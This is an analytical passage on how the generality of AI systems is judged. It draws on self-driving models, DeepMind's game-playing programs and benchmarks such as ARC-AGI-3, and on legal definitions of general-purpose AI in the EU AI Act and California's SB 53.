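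Hwang and colleagues also tested whether Gemini's general training helped with driving. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, EMMA's planned positions were on average 0.32 meters from where the human driver went. The same network without Gemini's training was off by 0.37 meters. The general training therefore seems to help, but the benchmark is a weak test, because a simple network that ignores the cameras and uses only the car's own recent motion was off by 0.35 meters, less than EMMA without Gemini's training.

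Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving system built on a vision-language model whose training also covered robotics, health care, retail and manufacturing. The system writes a short explanation of what it is about to do and plans a path to match. In difficult scenes, it planned up to 12 percent more accurately than a version that produced only paths.

Some driving models can also answer questions. Hwang and colleagues trained EMMA to answer whether the road ahead was temporarily blocked. When trained on that question alone, EMMA did better than people if the testers counted people's "unsure" answers as mistakes, but worse if they excluded those examples. Training it first on lane mapping improved the results. The question is still about driving, and the researchers call EMMA a "generalist" only within driving.

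These results are fairly good evidence that broad training improves driving. Showing that driving systems have general abilities would require evidence of transfer from driving to unrelated tasks, which none of these tests measured.

### One task or hundreds

J3016 treats driving as one task with six parts. EMMA's developers sort driving decisions into 12 categories. Nvidia's list has 15: seven for speed, such as yielding or following the car ahead, and eight for direction, such as turning or changing lanes. Labellers can choose at most one from each group, which allows 71 combinations besides choosing none. Distinguishing day from night and wet roads from dry would raise the number to 284.

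Under the ten-task threshold that Moës proposed, the same car would be narrow by SAE International's list of tasks and general-purpose by either developer's list.

If testers merge tasks that systems always pass or fail together, the number of tasks depends on which systems they test. Adaptive cruise control manages speed but not steering, so a tester who includes driver-assistance systems would count these as separate tasks. A tester who compares only robotaxis might merge them, because every robotaxi does both.

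For a robotaxi, counting driving as one task is more convincing than counting each manoeuvre separately. Passengers can ask for a destination but not for a lane change alone, and a car that could turn left but not yield would be no use to them. Counting manoeuvres helps find gaps in the car's driving, but it adds little to a comparison with a chatbot, whose users ask for summaries, translations and code separately.

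### Two numbers or a whole path

Alpamayo-R1 represents motion with two numbers, acceleration and curvature (how sharply the car turns). It plans 64 pairs at a time, ten for each second of driving, so a complete path has 128 values. If each value had 1,024 possible levels, as Gato's joint forces do, one pair would carry at most 20 bits, about twice as much as a choice among 1,000 image labels. The whole path would carry at most 1,280 bits, about four-fifths of the 1,560 bits in 100 tokens of text.

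Treating the path as the unit therefore makes the car's output look almost as rich as a paragraph of text. But most of the possible sequences would take the car off the road. The car also has little reason to follow a path to its end, since Alpamayo-R1 can plan a new one in about a tenth of a second. Counting modalities avoids this problem because the pair and the path are both physical actions.

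The number of output modalities is less certain when a driving system produces text. Alpamayo-R1 produces text explanations as well as paths, so it has two modalities. EMMA outputs everything as text, including the coordinates of its path and the size and position of each object it detects. A tester who counts only what the network produces would give it one modality, or at least two if they include the movement that other software derives from its coordinates.

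Alpamayo-R1's text adds little breadth because its training explanations are built around the 15 driving decisions. Its explanations can also contradict its driving, although further training made the two 37 percent more consistent. EMMA planned about equally well whether it gave its explanation before or after the path. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a car short of time could produce the path first and skip the explanation. That would reduce the number of modalities without worsening the car's driving.

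The result also depends on whether one rates the car or the model behind it. Waymo uses its foundation model for driving, a simulator and an automated critic. Waymo (2026) describes a related model that generates camera and lidar images of imaginary traffic. Passengers never receive these images, so the images count toward the breadth of Waymo's models but not of its cars.

### Whether driving needs general intelligence

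Some people hold that full self-driving requires general intelligence because nobody can list every situation a car will meet. Waymo's own examples support this argument. A police officer directing traffic may contradict the signals, and a burning vehicle may leave a lane clear but unsafe. A human driver handles such cases with knowledge gained mostly away from the road. On this view, a system trained only on driving will keep meeting situations that its data did not cover.

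The opposing view is that robotaxis already drive well without being able to do much else. Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It gave more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California that month, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo calculates that, across 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

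This record shows that a system can drive more safely than people without being able to cook or write contracts. But the record covers only a restricted version of driving. Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and the Santa Monica case shows that people still help them remotely. Tesla's robotaxis also have boundaries. Their whole Houston service area is about the size of the nearly 250 square miles that Waymo added across five cities in October 2026, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

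A good average can also hide failures on easy problems. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that passed a stopped school bus while children were boarding, one of several such incidents. Learner drivers know to stop in this situation. If the driving software was at fault, the incident shows a gap in its generality within driving that a crash rate alone would not reveal.

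The two sides are partly talking about different levels of automation. Waymo's record is strong evidence that Level 4 driving doesn't require general intelligence, but it can't show what Level 5 would require. Even Level 5 might need less than the first view suggests, since Chollet gives it as an example of broad rather than extreme generalization.

People still disagree about whether companies can extend the operational design domain to nearly every road by adding more maps and driving data. Waymo's growth suggests that they can extend it far. But Waymo also added a Gemini-trained model specifically for rare scenes, which suggests that its engineers did not expect driving data to be enough there. Waymo says such models are too slow and too weak in spatial awareness to drive by themselves, so general knowledge is at most part of the solution. Testing the same cars on rare scenes with and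 without that model would show how much they depend on it.

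## Game-playing systems

The harder problem with game-playing programs is deciding what to count as the system, whereas with self-driving cars much depends on how finely one divides a single task. Between 2016 and 2019, Google's DeepMind built a series of programs, from AlphaGo to MuZero. The series covered a growing range of games with less and less human help, but each trained program played only one game.

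### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo plays Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. It learned first from the games of human experts and then by playing against itself. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) describes how its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without the human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero was as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had faced the champion Lee Sedol. It later beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0.

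*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore promising lines of play. Training then moves the network's estimates closer to what the search found and to how the game ended.

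To make AlphaGo Zero's method work for chess, Silver and colleagues removed some features that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero was designed for games that end in a win or a loss, but many chess games are drawn. It also relied on being able to rotate or reflect the Go board without changing the game, which isn't possible in chess because pawns move in only one direction. The resulting program, AlphaZero, played 100 games against each of three leading programs. It won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish at chess, won 90 and lost eight against Elmo at shogi, and beat AlphaGo Zero 60–40 at Go.

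AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game. Its search used them to work out the position after each possible move, to recognize the end of a game and to score the result. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with a model that the program learns for itself. Their program, MuZero, has three parts:

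- The first turns the board or screen into an array of numbers.
- The second takes that array and a possible move, and predicts the next array and any points scored.
- The third estimates which moves are promising and how the game will turn out.

The search runs entirely on these predictions. The arrays don't have to describe the board in a way a person would recognize, as long as they lead to good predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Because it didn't need a simulator, Schrittwieser and colleagues could also train it on 57 Atari video games, using only the screen, its own past actions and the points scored. MuZero still has to be given the list of legal moves in the current position, and it doesn't directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker.

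| Program | Games | Knowledge supplied | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | Rules, symmetries of the board, experts' games | Placing a stone |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | Rules, symmetries of the board | Placing a stone |
| AlphaZero | Go, chess, shogi | Rules | Also moving pieces and, in shogi, returning captured ones to the board |
| MuZero | The same three and 57 Atari games | Legal moves in the current position | Also joystick and button actions |

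The range of games grew without a matching increase in the number of possible moves. AlphaZero chooses among 362 moves in Go, 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi, though not all of them are legal in any given position. MuZero added 57 Atari games to these three, each with at most 18 actions, the smallest set of outputs in the series. This is another reason not to measure breadth by the number of possible outputs.

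### One algorithm and sixty networks

Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, starting from random weights. The networks also differ in shape. The chess network takes in an 8-by-8 board with 119 layers of information, while the Go network takes in a 19-by-19 board with 17. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero's architecture general but points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

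MuZero likewise needs a separate network for each of its 60 games. For each Atari game, the main version learned from 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Schrittwieser and colleagues also changed some settings between board games and Atari games. For example, the search ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

The MuZero algorithm has learned to play 60 games, but no single network it has produced plays all of them. A MuZero network trained for chess performs one task and produces one kind of output. It plans well, but only on chess positions.

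Gutierrez and colleagues call AlphaGo narrow but list MuZero as a general-purpose system, alongside GPT-3 and Gato. They describe MuZero as starting with no knowledge of its virtual surroundings and then continuously learning about them. This fairly describes the algorithm during training, but a network that has been trained on chess can play only chess.

Their own definition doesn't support the classification. If the system is a trained network, it is fixed-purpose because it performs only the task it was trained for. If the system is the algorithm, people can adapt it to 60 tasks, but they have to train it intentionally and specifically for each one, and the definition requires at least some tasks without such training. MuZero's developers also had to choose each game before training, whereas GPT-3's tasks can be chosen afterwards.

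The contrast with AlphaGo is also uneven because it compares an algorithm with a trained program. DeepMind turned AlphaGo Zero into AlphaZero with fairly modest changes, so the method behind the Go programs could be adapted to other games too. If having a learning method that can be used for many tasks made a system general, a fixed-label image classifier would also be general.

An algorithm's generality has practical value. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest that game makers could retrain one architecture to control characters in different games instead of designing each character's behavior separately. But a single trained network has none of that breadth, so MuZero is best described as a general learning algorithm that produces narrow players.

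*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) also classes AlphaZero as narrow, although it plays three games. By the paper's standard, a general program would learn chess and then apply that expertise to similar games such as shogi. Researchers could easily test a weaker form of transfer. They could start shogi training with the parts of a chess network that fit both games, then count how many fewer practice games this network needs than one that starts with random weights. The AlphaZero results don't show whether such transfer occurs, because every network was trained from scratch.

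### Whether the best players are the most general

Researchers who treat the algorithm as the system can still measure how evenly it succeeds across games. Schrittwieser and colleagues scored MuZero on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the level of a human tester. MuZero averaged 4,999 over the 57 Atari games, compared with 4,025 for R2D2, the best earlier program. But MuZero beat the human tester in 51 games, one fewer than R2D2.

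MuZero's average was so high because of enormous scores in a few games, including more than 28,000 in *Time Pilot*. It scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge* and did worse than random play in *Skiing* and *Solaris*. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) designed Agent57 to fix this kind of unevenness. It learns a range of strategies, from mostly exploring to mostly collecting points, and adjusts which ones it uses during training. Agent57 was the first program to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. Measured by the number of games in which a program reaches human level, it was the most general Atari algorithm of its time.

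In his 2019 paper, Hernández-Orallo observes that Atari systems of this kind have to relearn from scratch when a game changes even slightly. His own data come from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, which was designed to reward generality. Its games were new to the programs, so entrants could not tune for particular games. Each program received a structured description of the game's state instead of a picture, and a simulator for trying out moves.

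Hernández-Orallo analysed 23 programs on 49 games. He treated each game's five levels as separate tasks, 245 in all, and each program attempted every level five times. If the programs differed mainly in general skill at games, those that did well at one task would usually do well at the others. But the average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, and about 42 percent of task pairs had no positive correlation. A single general factor accounted for 22 percent of the variation in scores. Hernández-Orallo concludes that the best programs were "not really general-purpose game players".

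He also tested whether the pattern changed among the stronger programs. When he sorted the programs by overall score and compared groups of them, the correlation did not clearly rise or fall. When he also matched stronger programs with harder tasks, it seemed to rise slightly, but most of the increases were not statistically significant. The data therefore give little reason to think that the best-scoring programs were more or less general than the rest. This fits the near-zero correlation between capability and generality that he and his colleagues later found for Atari systems.

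The correlation of 0.106 probably understates how much the programs' skills carried over between games. On some tasks every program scored zero, and a correlation can't be calculated when all the scores are the same, so Hernández-Orallo added a tiny random number to each result. The scores on those tasks were then only noise. If a fifth of the tasks were like this, a correlation of 0.17 among the others would fall to roughly 0.11 across all of them. Even 0.17 would be weak, though one of the 23 programs could still have been fairly general.

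A second experiment in the same paper shows how a scoring rule can make programs appear general. Hernández-Orallo placed 400 small, randomly generated programs in simple worlds, each a ring of cells containing 0 or 1, and rewarded them for being surrounded by 1s. The average correlation between 256 such worlds was 0.125, a little higher than between the video games. But a program could do well in many of the worlds just by writing 1s. When he reversed the goal in half of the worlds and let the programs see their rewards, the correlation fell to 0.004. A high correlation between tasks may therefore mean only that the same trick works on all of them.

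### Two rankings of generality

In *Levels of AGI* (2024), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank AI systems by performance and generality. They class a system as either narrow, meaning it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, meaning it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance levels rise from "Emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" (at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults) to "Superhuman". According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), Morris and colleagues place AlphaGo at "Virtuoso Narrow", along with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

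AlphaZero and MuZero would stay in the narrow column of this ranking, because a set of board games or arcade games is still clearly scoped. A system that plays 60 games therefore ranks as no more general than one that plays a single game. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* adds a middle column, "Broad", for systems that handle diverse, complex tasks in several domains, but a system that plays 60 games would probably not qualify for that either.

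Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide generality more finely. Above a zero level for systems that can't do anything, they have five levels:

1. The system masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer its skill even to closely related ones.
2. It masters a set of closely related tasks with a common structure, such as board games.
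3. It works in several domains that need different cognitive abilities, such as language, logic and creativity.
4. It works in most domains of human cognitive tasks.
5. It can do every cognitive task that people can.

The scale places AlphaGo at level 1, a Waymo car at level 2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at level 3. The AlphaZero algorithm fits the definition of level 2 almost word for word, but each trained AlphaZero network belongs at level 1. The MuZero algorithm is around level 2 or 3, depending on whether one thinks video games and board games need different cognitive abilities, and its trained networks are also at level 1. Anyone using the scale therefore has to say first whether they are ranking the algorithm or the network.

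Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the Waymo car a level above AlphaGo for generality because driving consists of several tasks. But one could also divide Go into tasks, such as choosing an opening, capturing stones and counting territory.

Both rankings depend mainly on which tasks a system has mastered, so they can hide large differences in ability. A system that put AlphaZero's three networks behind one menu would reach level 2, although none of the networks would have gained any ability, as with the voice assistant. Hernández-Orallo describes a more sophisticated version, a "big switch" that recognizes the type of problem and passes it to a specialized system. He sees no strict line between such a bundle and a general system, since even a general system may need to explore a task before choosing an approach.

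A ranking by tasks also doesn't show which abilities a system uses. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that giving MuZero more time to search improved its play a great deal in Go but only slightly in Atari games, where the gains stopped at about 100 simulations. It played Atari games well even with a single simulation, choosing moves without looking ahead. Planning therefore matters much less to the Atari networks than to the Go network. A ranking by tasks puts all of them at level 1 because each plays one game, while an ability profile would show this difference.

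Outputs are not a factor in either ranking. ChatGPT-3.5 produces only text and reaches level 3, while a Waymo car produces physical movement and reaches level 2. The ratings don't reflect the fact that the two systems have no output in common. Morris and colleagues also exclude physical tasks from their definition of a general system, so if a robot could both answer questions and do housework, the housework would not raise its rating.

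Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define their lower levels using the word "master", which makes generality depend partly on capability. A program that played every board game at a beginner's level would be broad and weak, but it might not reach level 2. Morris and colleagues avoid this by rating performance on a separate scale, but they have only two categories for breadth. Burnell and colleagues, whose plan for testing ten cognitive faculties follows on from *Levels of AGI*, say that the field still lacks measurements covering the full breadth of human cognition.

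### Playing unfamiliar games

The clearest evidence of general game-playing would come from one trained system that plays games it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026 to test this. Its games are simple, abstract and turn-based, and are played on a colored grid. They have no instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. At launch, people could solve all of the games, but the best AI models scored under 1 percent.

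ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent by November 2026, using a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

These models are general in a way that AlphaZero and MuZero are not. A single trained model plays many games without being told the rules or practicing each one for years, and it can also write code and summarize contracts. Learning new skills is part of what Morris and colleagues require of a general system, and ARC-AGI-3 tests this fairly directly. A perfect score alone would show only level 2 generality on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, since the games are closely related and share a format. These models deserve a higher rating because of the other tasks they can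 do.

The setup is the software that shows the model each state of the game and sends the model's moves back to the game. It can also affect how much the model remembers from earlier turns. The gap of almost 30 points between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores therefore comes from the setup. Only the standard scores allow a fair comparison with Claude Fable 5.2, which is ahead by almost nine points.

How strongly the 100 percent result supports a claim of generality depends on what the adaptation contains. If it only lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, for example, it gives the model no information about the games and should help with other long tasks too, so the result would be good evidence of breadth. But if engineers had studied the games and built in advice about what to try first, they would have done part of the discovery themselves. Chollet's distinction between situations new to the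 system and situations new to its developers applies here. The best check would be to run the unchanged setup on games its designers had not seen.

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, which makes it harder to separate breadth from efficiency in the score. A score of 70 percent could come from a system that solves every game with some wasted moves, or from one that solves most games efficiently and fails the rest. A claim about generality therefore needs the results for each game as well as the total.

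ARC-AGI-3 also gives a player time to think between moves, which many video games don't. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is an agent that plays 3D games in real time. It is built on a Gemini model, gets information about the game only from the screen, and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. Users tell it what to do in ordinary language, and it can answer them, so it produces both text and actions.

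Google DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in games it had not been trained on, including the survival game *ASKA* and a research version of Minecraft, and reports that it completed more tasks than the first SIMA. The company acknowledges that the agent has a short memory and struggles with long tasks and precise control. Unlike MuZero, SIMA 2 is a single trained system that plays many games, so both the agent and the method that produced it have breadth.

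SIMA 2 and the models that play ARC-AGI-3 have shown different kinds of generality. A user tells SIMA 2 the goal, and it has to navigate an unfamiliar world and control a character in real time. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the goal but can act slowly on a simple grid. Giving SIMA 2 a new 3D game without instructions would test whether it can discover the goal while acting in real time.

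## How laws decide which AI models are general

A benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 measures breadth by having a finished model attempt many tasks. Lawmakers need a test companies can apply to their own models, preferably before training them. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by the tasks it can perform, but the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, looks first at how much computing power was used to train the model and what kind of output it produces.

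Providers of models classified as general-purpose must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Later that month, it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-data summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

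### The definition in Article 3(63)

The Act's definition combines several phrases that refer to different things:

| Phrase in Article 3(63) | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| "a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale" | Training method, as an example and not a requirement |
| "displays significant generality" | Not specified |
| "competently performing" | Capability |
| "a wide range of distinct tasks" | Tasks |
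| "a variety of downstream systems or applications" | Domain, meaning places of use |

Self-supervision means learning from data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. Abilities and outputs aren't part of the legal definition.

The task condition is looser than the one Gutierrez and colleagues proposed, because it doesn't require the model to perform any task that its developer didn't train it for. The domain phrase resembles the "plurality of contexts" in the 2022 drafts. An image classifier still satisfies the domain phrase, but it can't perform the wide range of tasks that the Act now also requires. The word "competently" excludes a model that does many things badly, although the Act sets no minimum level of performance.

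The Commission treats "significant generality" and the task condition as separate requirements, since a model that fails either one is not general-purpose. "Significant generality" is still the hardest phrase to interpret, and it may only restate the task condition.

The recitals, the Act's explanatory preamble, discuss size and output. Recital 98 describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, as significantly general and competent at a wide range of tasks. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose AI model, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

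The definition applies to models, whereas the early drafts applied to systems, and this answers some of the questions about what to count. Each model inside a voice assistant must be classified separately, however many functions the assistant has. The Commission also considers a model to begin with its large initial training run, so each of MuZero's 60 networks would be a separate model, and the algorithm that produced them would not be a model.

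The EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which was published on July 24, 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 3(63) did not change.

### The compute and output test

The Commission explained how it would apply the definition in July 2025, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model is presumptively general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

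- Its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it.
- It can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

For many large language models, developers can estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with one billion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3, released in 2020, would also pass it, because training its 175 billion parameters on roughly 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations.

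The Commission chose the threshold to match the one billion parameters in recital 98, but the two measures can give different results. One of its reference models has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² operations, because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³ operations, after training on 36 trillion tokens. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so a model with an estimated 8 × 10²² operations could actually be just above the threshold.

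A working paper from April 2025 had proposed a threshold of 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The European Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models on its original list were unrepresentative, because academic groups and nonprofits had trained them only for research. Freshfields points out that the higher threshold means fewer models are presumed to be general-purpose. The threshold therefore depends partly on which developers the Commission wanted to regulate, not only on how many tasks small models can do.

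The guidelines were first published as an approved draft, to be formally adopted once translation was finished, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. They are now available in all 24 official EU languages. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10²³ in July 2026.

### Why the Commission doesn't count tasks

The European Commission considered a precise list of tasks and capabilities unworkable because general-purpose models have so many uses. Uuk and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for an official list of tasks. Training compute, by contrast, is a single number that reflects model size and the amount of data. Developers can estimate it fairly easily, even before training begins, when there is no model to test.

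The Commission's output condition treats language output as a sign that a model has broad abilities and can therefore do many tasks. Models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission holds that no other modality gives them such a wide range of capabilities. Models that generate images or video usually have a narrower range of uses, but the Commission includes them because their visual output is flexible enough for many tasks.

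A model can produce language and take a lot of computing power to develop without being general. A transcription program, for example, produces language but cannot reason about what it has written down, and its developer may have used enormous computing power to make it accurate. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and may use benchmarks in the future, as its Joint Research Centre's framework would.

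### How the exceptions bring tasks back

A model that passes the test is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a model that fails may still be general-purpose if it meets both requirements. The range of tasks therefore remains the fundamental requirement, as the law firm Bird & Bird emphasizes in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

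The European Commission illustrates this with eight specialized models, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. The model that plays chess or video games and the one that simulates weather or physical systems fail the output condition. The other six transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, fill in missing parts of images, compose songs or produce sound effects. They pass both conditions but are still not general-purpose if they can do only a narrow set of tasks.

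The early drafts would have covered a simple speech recognizer, so excluding transcription fixes one of their best-known faults. The sound-effects model can produce speech, but the speech becomes inconsistent during even a brief conversation. Its language is too poor to support other tasks, so producing the right kind of output does not make the model more general.

The two image-editing examples don't quite fit the Commission's wording. The output condition refers to generating images from text, but a program that sharpens a photograph starts from an image. Read literally, the condition would exclude both models. The Commission instead says that they meet the condition, then excludes them for their narrow range of tasks. Both readings exclude these two models, but a developer applying the test to a less obvious image model would not know which reading to follow.

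### Classifiers, cars, games, images and proteins

The table shows how the test applies to some systems from earlier sections and to a biological model. Each is assumed to have been trained with 10²⁴ operations, so that only outputs and tasks affect the result.

| Model | Passes the output condition | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-label image classifier | No | Not general-purpose |
| Driving model that outputs only a path | No | Not general-purpose |
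| Driving model that also explains itself in text | Yes | Not general-purpose if it can only drive |
| MuZero network | No | Not general-purpose |
| Text-to-image generator | Yes | General-purpose |
| Model that generates DNA and protein sequences | Probably not | Unclear |

The classifier selects its label from a fixed list rather than generating text, so it fails the output condition. CLIP also selects from a list and fails too, but its users can write new labels, so its developer could not rule out the exception for models that fail the test. The outcome would depend on whether sorting animals and recognizing actions in videos count as "distinct tasks".

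Of the two driving models, only the one that adds a written explanation to its planned path meets the output condition, even though the explanation doesn't enable the car to do anything new. The task exception then corrects this first result, as it does for transcription.

An outside company that adapts a general-purpose model for driving becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original developer adapts the model, the Commission counts the result as a later stage of the same model. Taken literally, this means that a version that could only drive would still belong to a general-purpose model. This matters less for the finished car, because the EU AI Act leaves requirements for AI in motor vehicles mainly to vehicle legislation, according to Mayer Brown.

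Among the game players, Gato illustrates the threshold better than MuZero. It produces text and can do hundreds of tasks, but with 1.2 billion parameters, it would have needed about 14 trillion training tokens to reach 10²³ operations, many times more than the largest language models of 2022 used. Gato would almost certainly fall below the threshold, and a regulator would have to decide whether its uneven results across 604 tasks were competent enough for the exception. GPT-6.2 Astra qualifies because it produces text and can do many kinds of work; its success at unfamiliar games is irrelevant to the test.

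Outputs influence the Commission's decision most in the case of the image generator. The Commission reasons that a wide range of pictures can serve a wide range of tasks, such as designing a logo or illustrating a book, although drawing what a description specifies could also be seen as a single task. The same reasoning would apply to the song generator, which also takes text prompts and whose music could serve films, advertisements and games. Yet the Commission describes composing songs as a narrow set of tasks and doesn't explain the difference.

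Image generators can also be hard to place on the compute scale. One of the Commission's reference models is an image generator with a billion parameters, trained for 200,000 hours on graphics processors. If the processors have a speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and a utilization of 50 percent, as assumed, the training compute is 1.08 × 10²³ operations. This exceeds the threshold by much less than the permitted error.

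Biological sequences can be written as letters, but the Commission chose language because models use it to communicate and reason. The guidelines count computer code as text and do not mention DNA. Still, a single biological model might design proteins, predict the effects of mutations and classify genes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts some molecular models as general-purpose for this kind of reason, and the exception would let the Commission do the same. However, the Act exempts models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research, so its rules would not cover some biological models, however general they are.

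### California's "generality of output"

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to ZwillGen. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks".

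The law doesn't explain "generality of output", but the phrase probably means a wide variety of content. It can't mean several modalities, because the law would then exclude text-only chatbots, and it was written largely for such models. Elsewhere, the law requires developers to list a regulated model's modalities in a transparency report when they release it.

"Designed for" makes the developer's aim part of the definition, while the European test depends on what the model can do. "Adaptable" is also a lower standard than "capable of competently performing", so the task condition alone might include an image classifier, since engineers can retrain it for new labels. The output condition excludes it, because nobody designs a classifier for generality of output.

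SB 53 imposes duties only on developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers narrowed the bill to exclude foundation models below that threshold in response to opponents' concerns. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

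California's law uses compute only to identify models near the frontier of capability, and it defines generality separately. The EU uses compute to judge both. It treats 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general and 10²⁵ as a sign that a general-purpose model is as capable as the most advanced models. Providers of models above the higher threshold must also assess and reduce "systemic risks".

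The European Commission's example of a model that is likely to be general-purpose is a language model trained on a broad range of internet text with 10²⁴ operations. Its developer would have the ordinary duties under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 would also treat the model as general, classing it as a foundation model, but would impose no duties on its developer because the training used only a hundredth of the compute that defines a frontier model.

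European and Californian law could differ on whether a very large biological model is general. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on sequences from across the living world would probably still fail the European output condition. In California, it would be a frontier model if varied DNA and protein sequences counted as "generality of output", but the statute gives courts little guidance on whether they do.

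The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute. It did not require the model to be general, so a chess program that met both thresholds would have qualified. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with lawmakers on changes that would bring it closer to California's law.

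Federal policy could still affect these state laws. According to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that called for a national framework and directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Under SB 53, state officials must align their recommendations with any federal definition where that fits the law's purposes.

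### Criticisms and replies

Even the guidelines don't define "significant generality." *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) raises this objection but suggests that the vagueness is probably deliberate, to allow for rapid changes in technology. That is a good reason for flexible wording in a statute, which takes years to amend, but a weaker one for guidelines that the Commission can revise whenever it needs to. All of the Commission's examples of specialized models have one obvious task. An example of a model that does ten or twenty tasks well would have made the boundary between specialized and general models much clearer to developers.

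Compute is also a poor substitute for breadth, as the Commission concedes, and using it can misclassify models in both directions. A developer can spend 10²⁴ operations on transcription alone. A small model can also become broad by learning from the outputs of a larger one (distillation), and developers don't have to count the compute that went into the larger model. A model with one billion parameters, trained from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, would use about 6 × 10²² operations and fail the test, however much it had learned from the larger model. As training methods improve, more models may become general below the threshold.

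The Commission replies that many companies have to classify their models and need conditions that are simple to check. This argument is convincing for most language models. The makers of a large chatbot and a small classifier can both classify their models in minutes, whereas a broad set of task tests would take time and money to reach the same answer.

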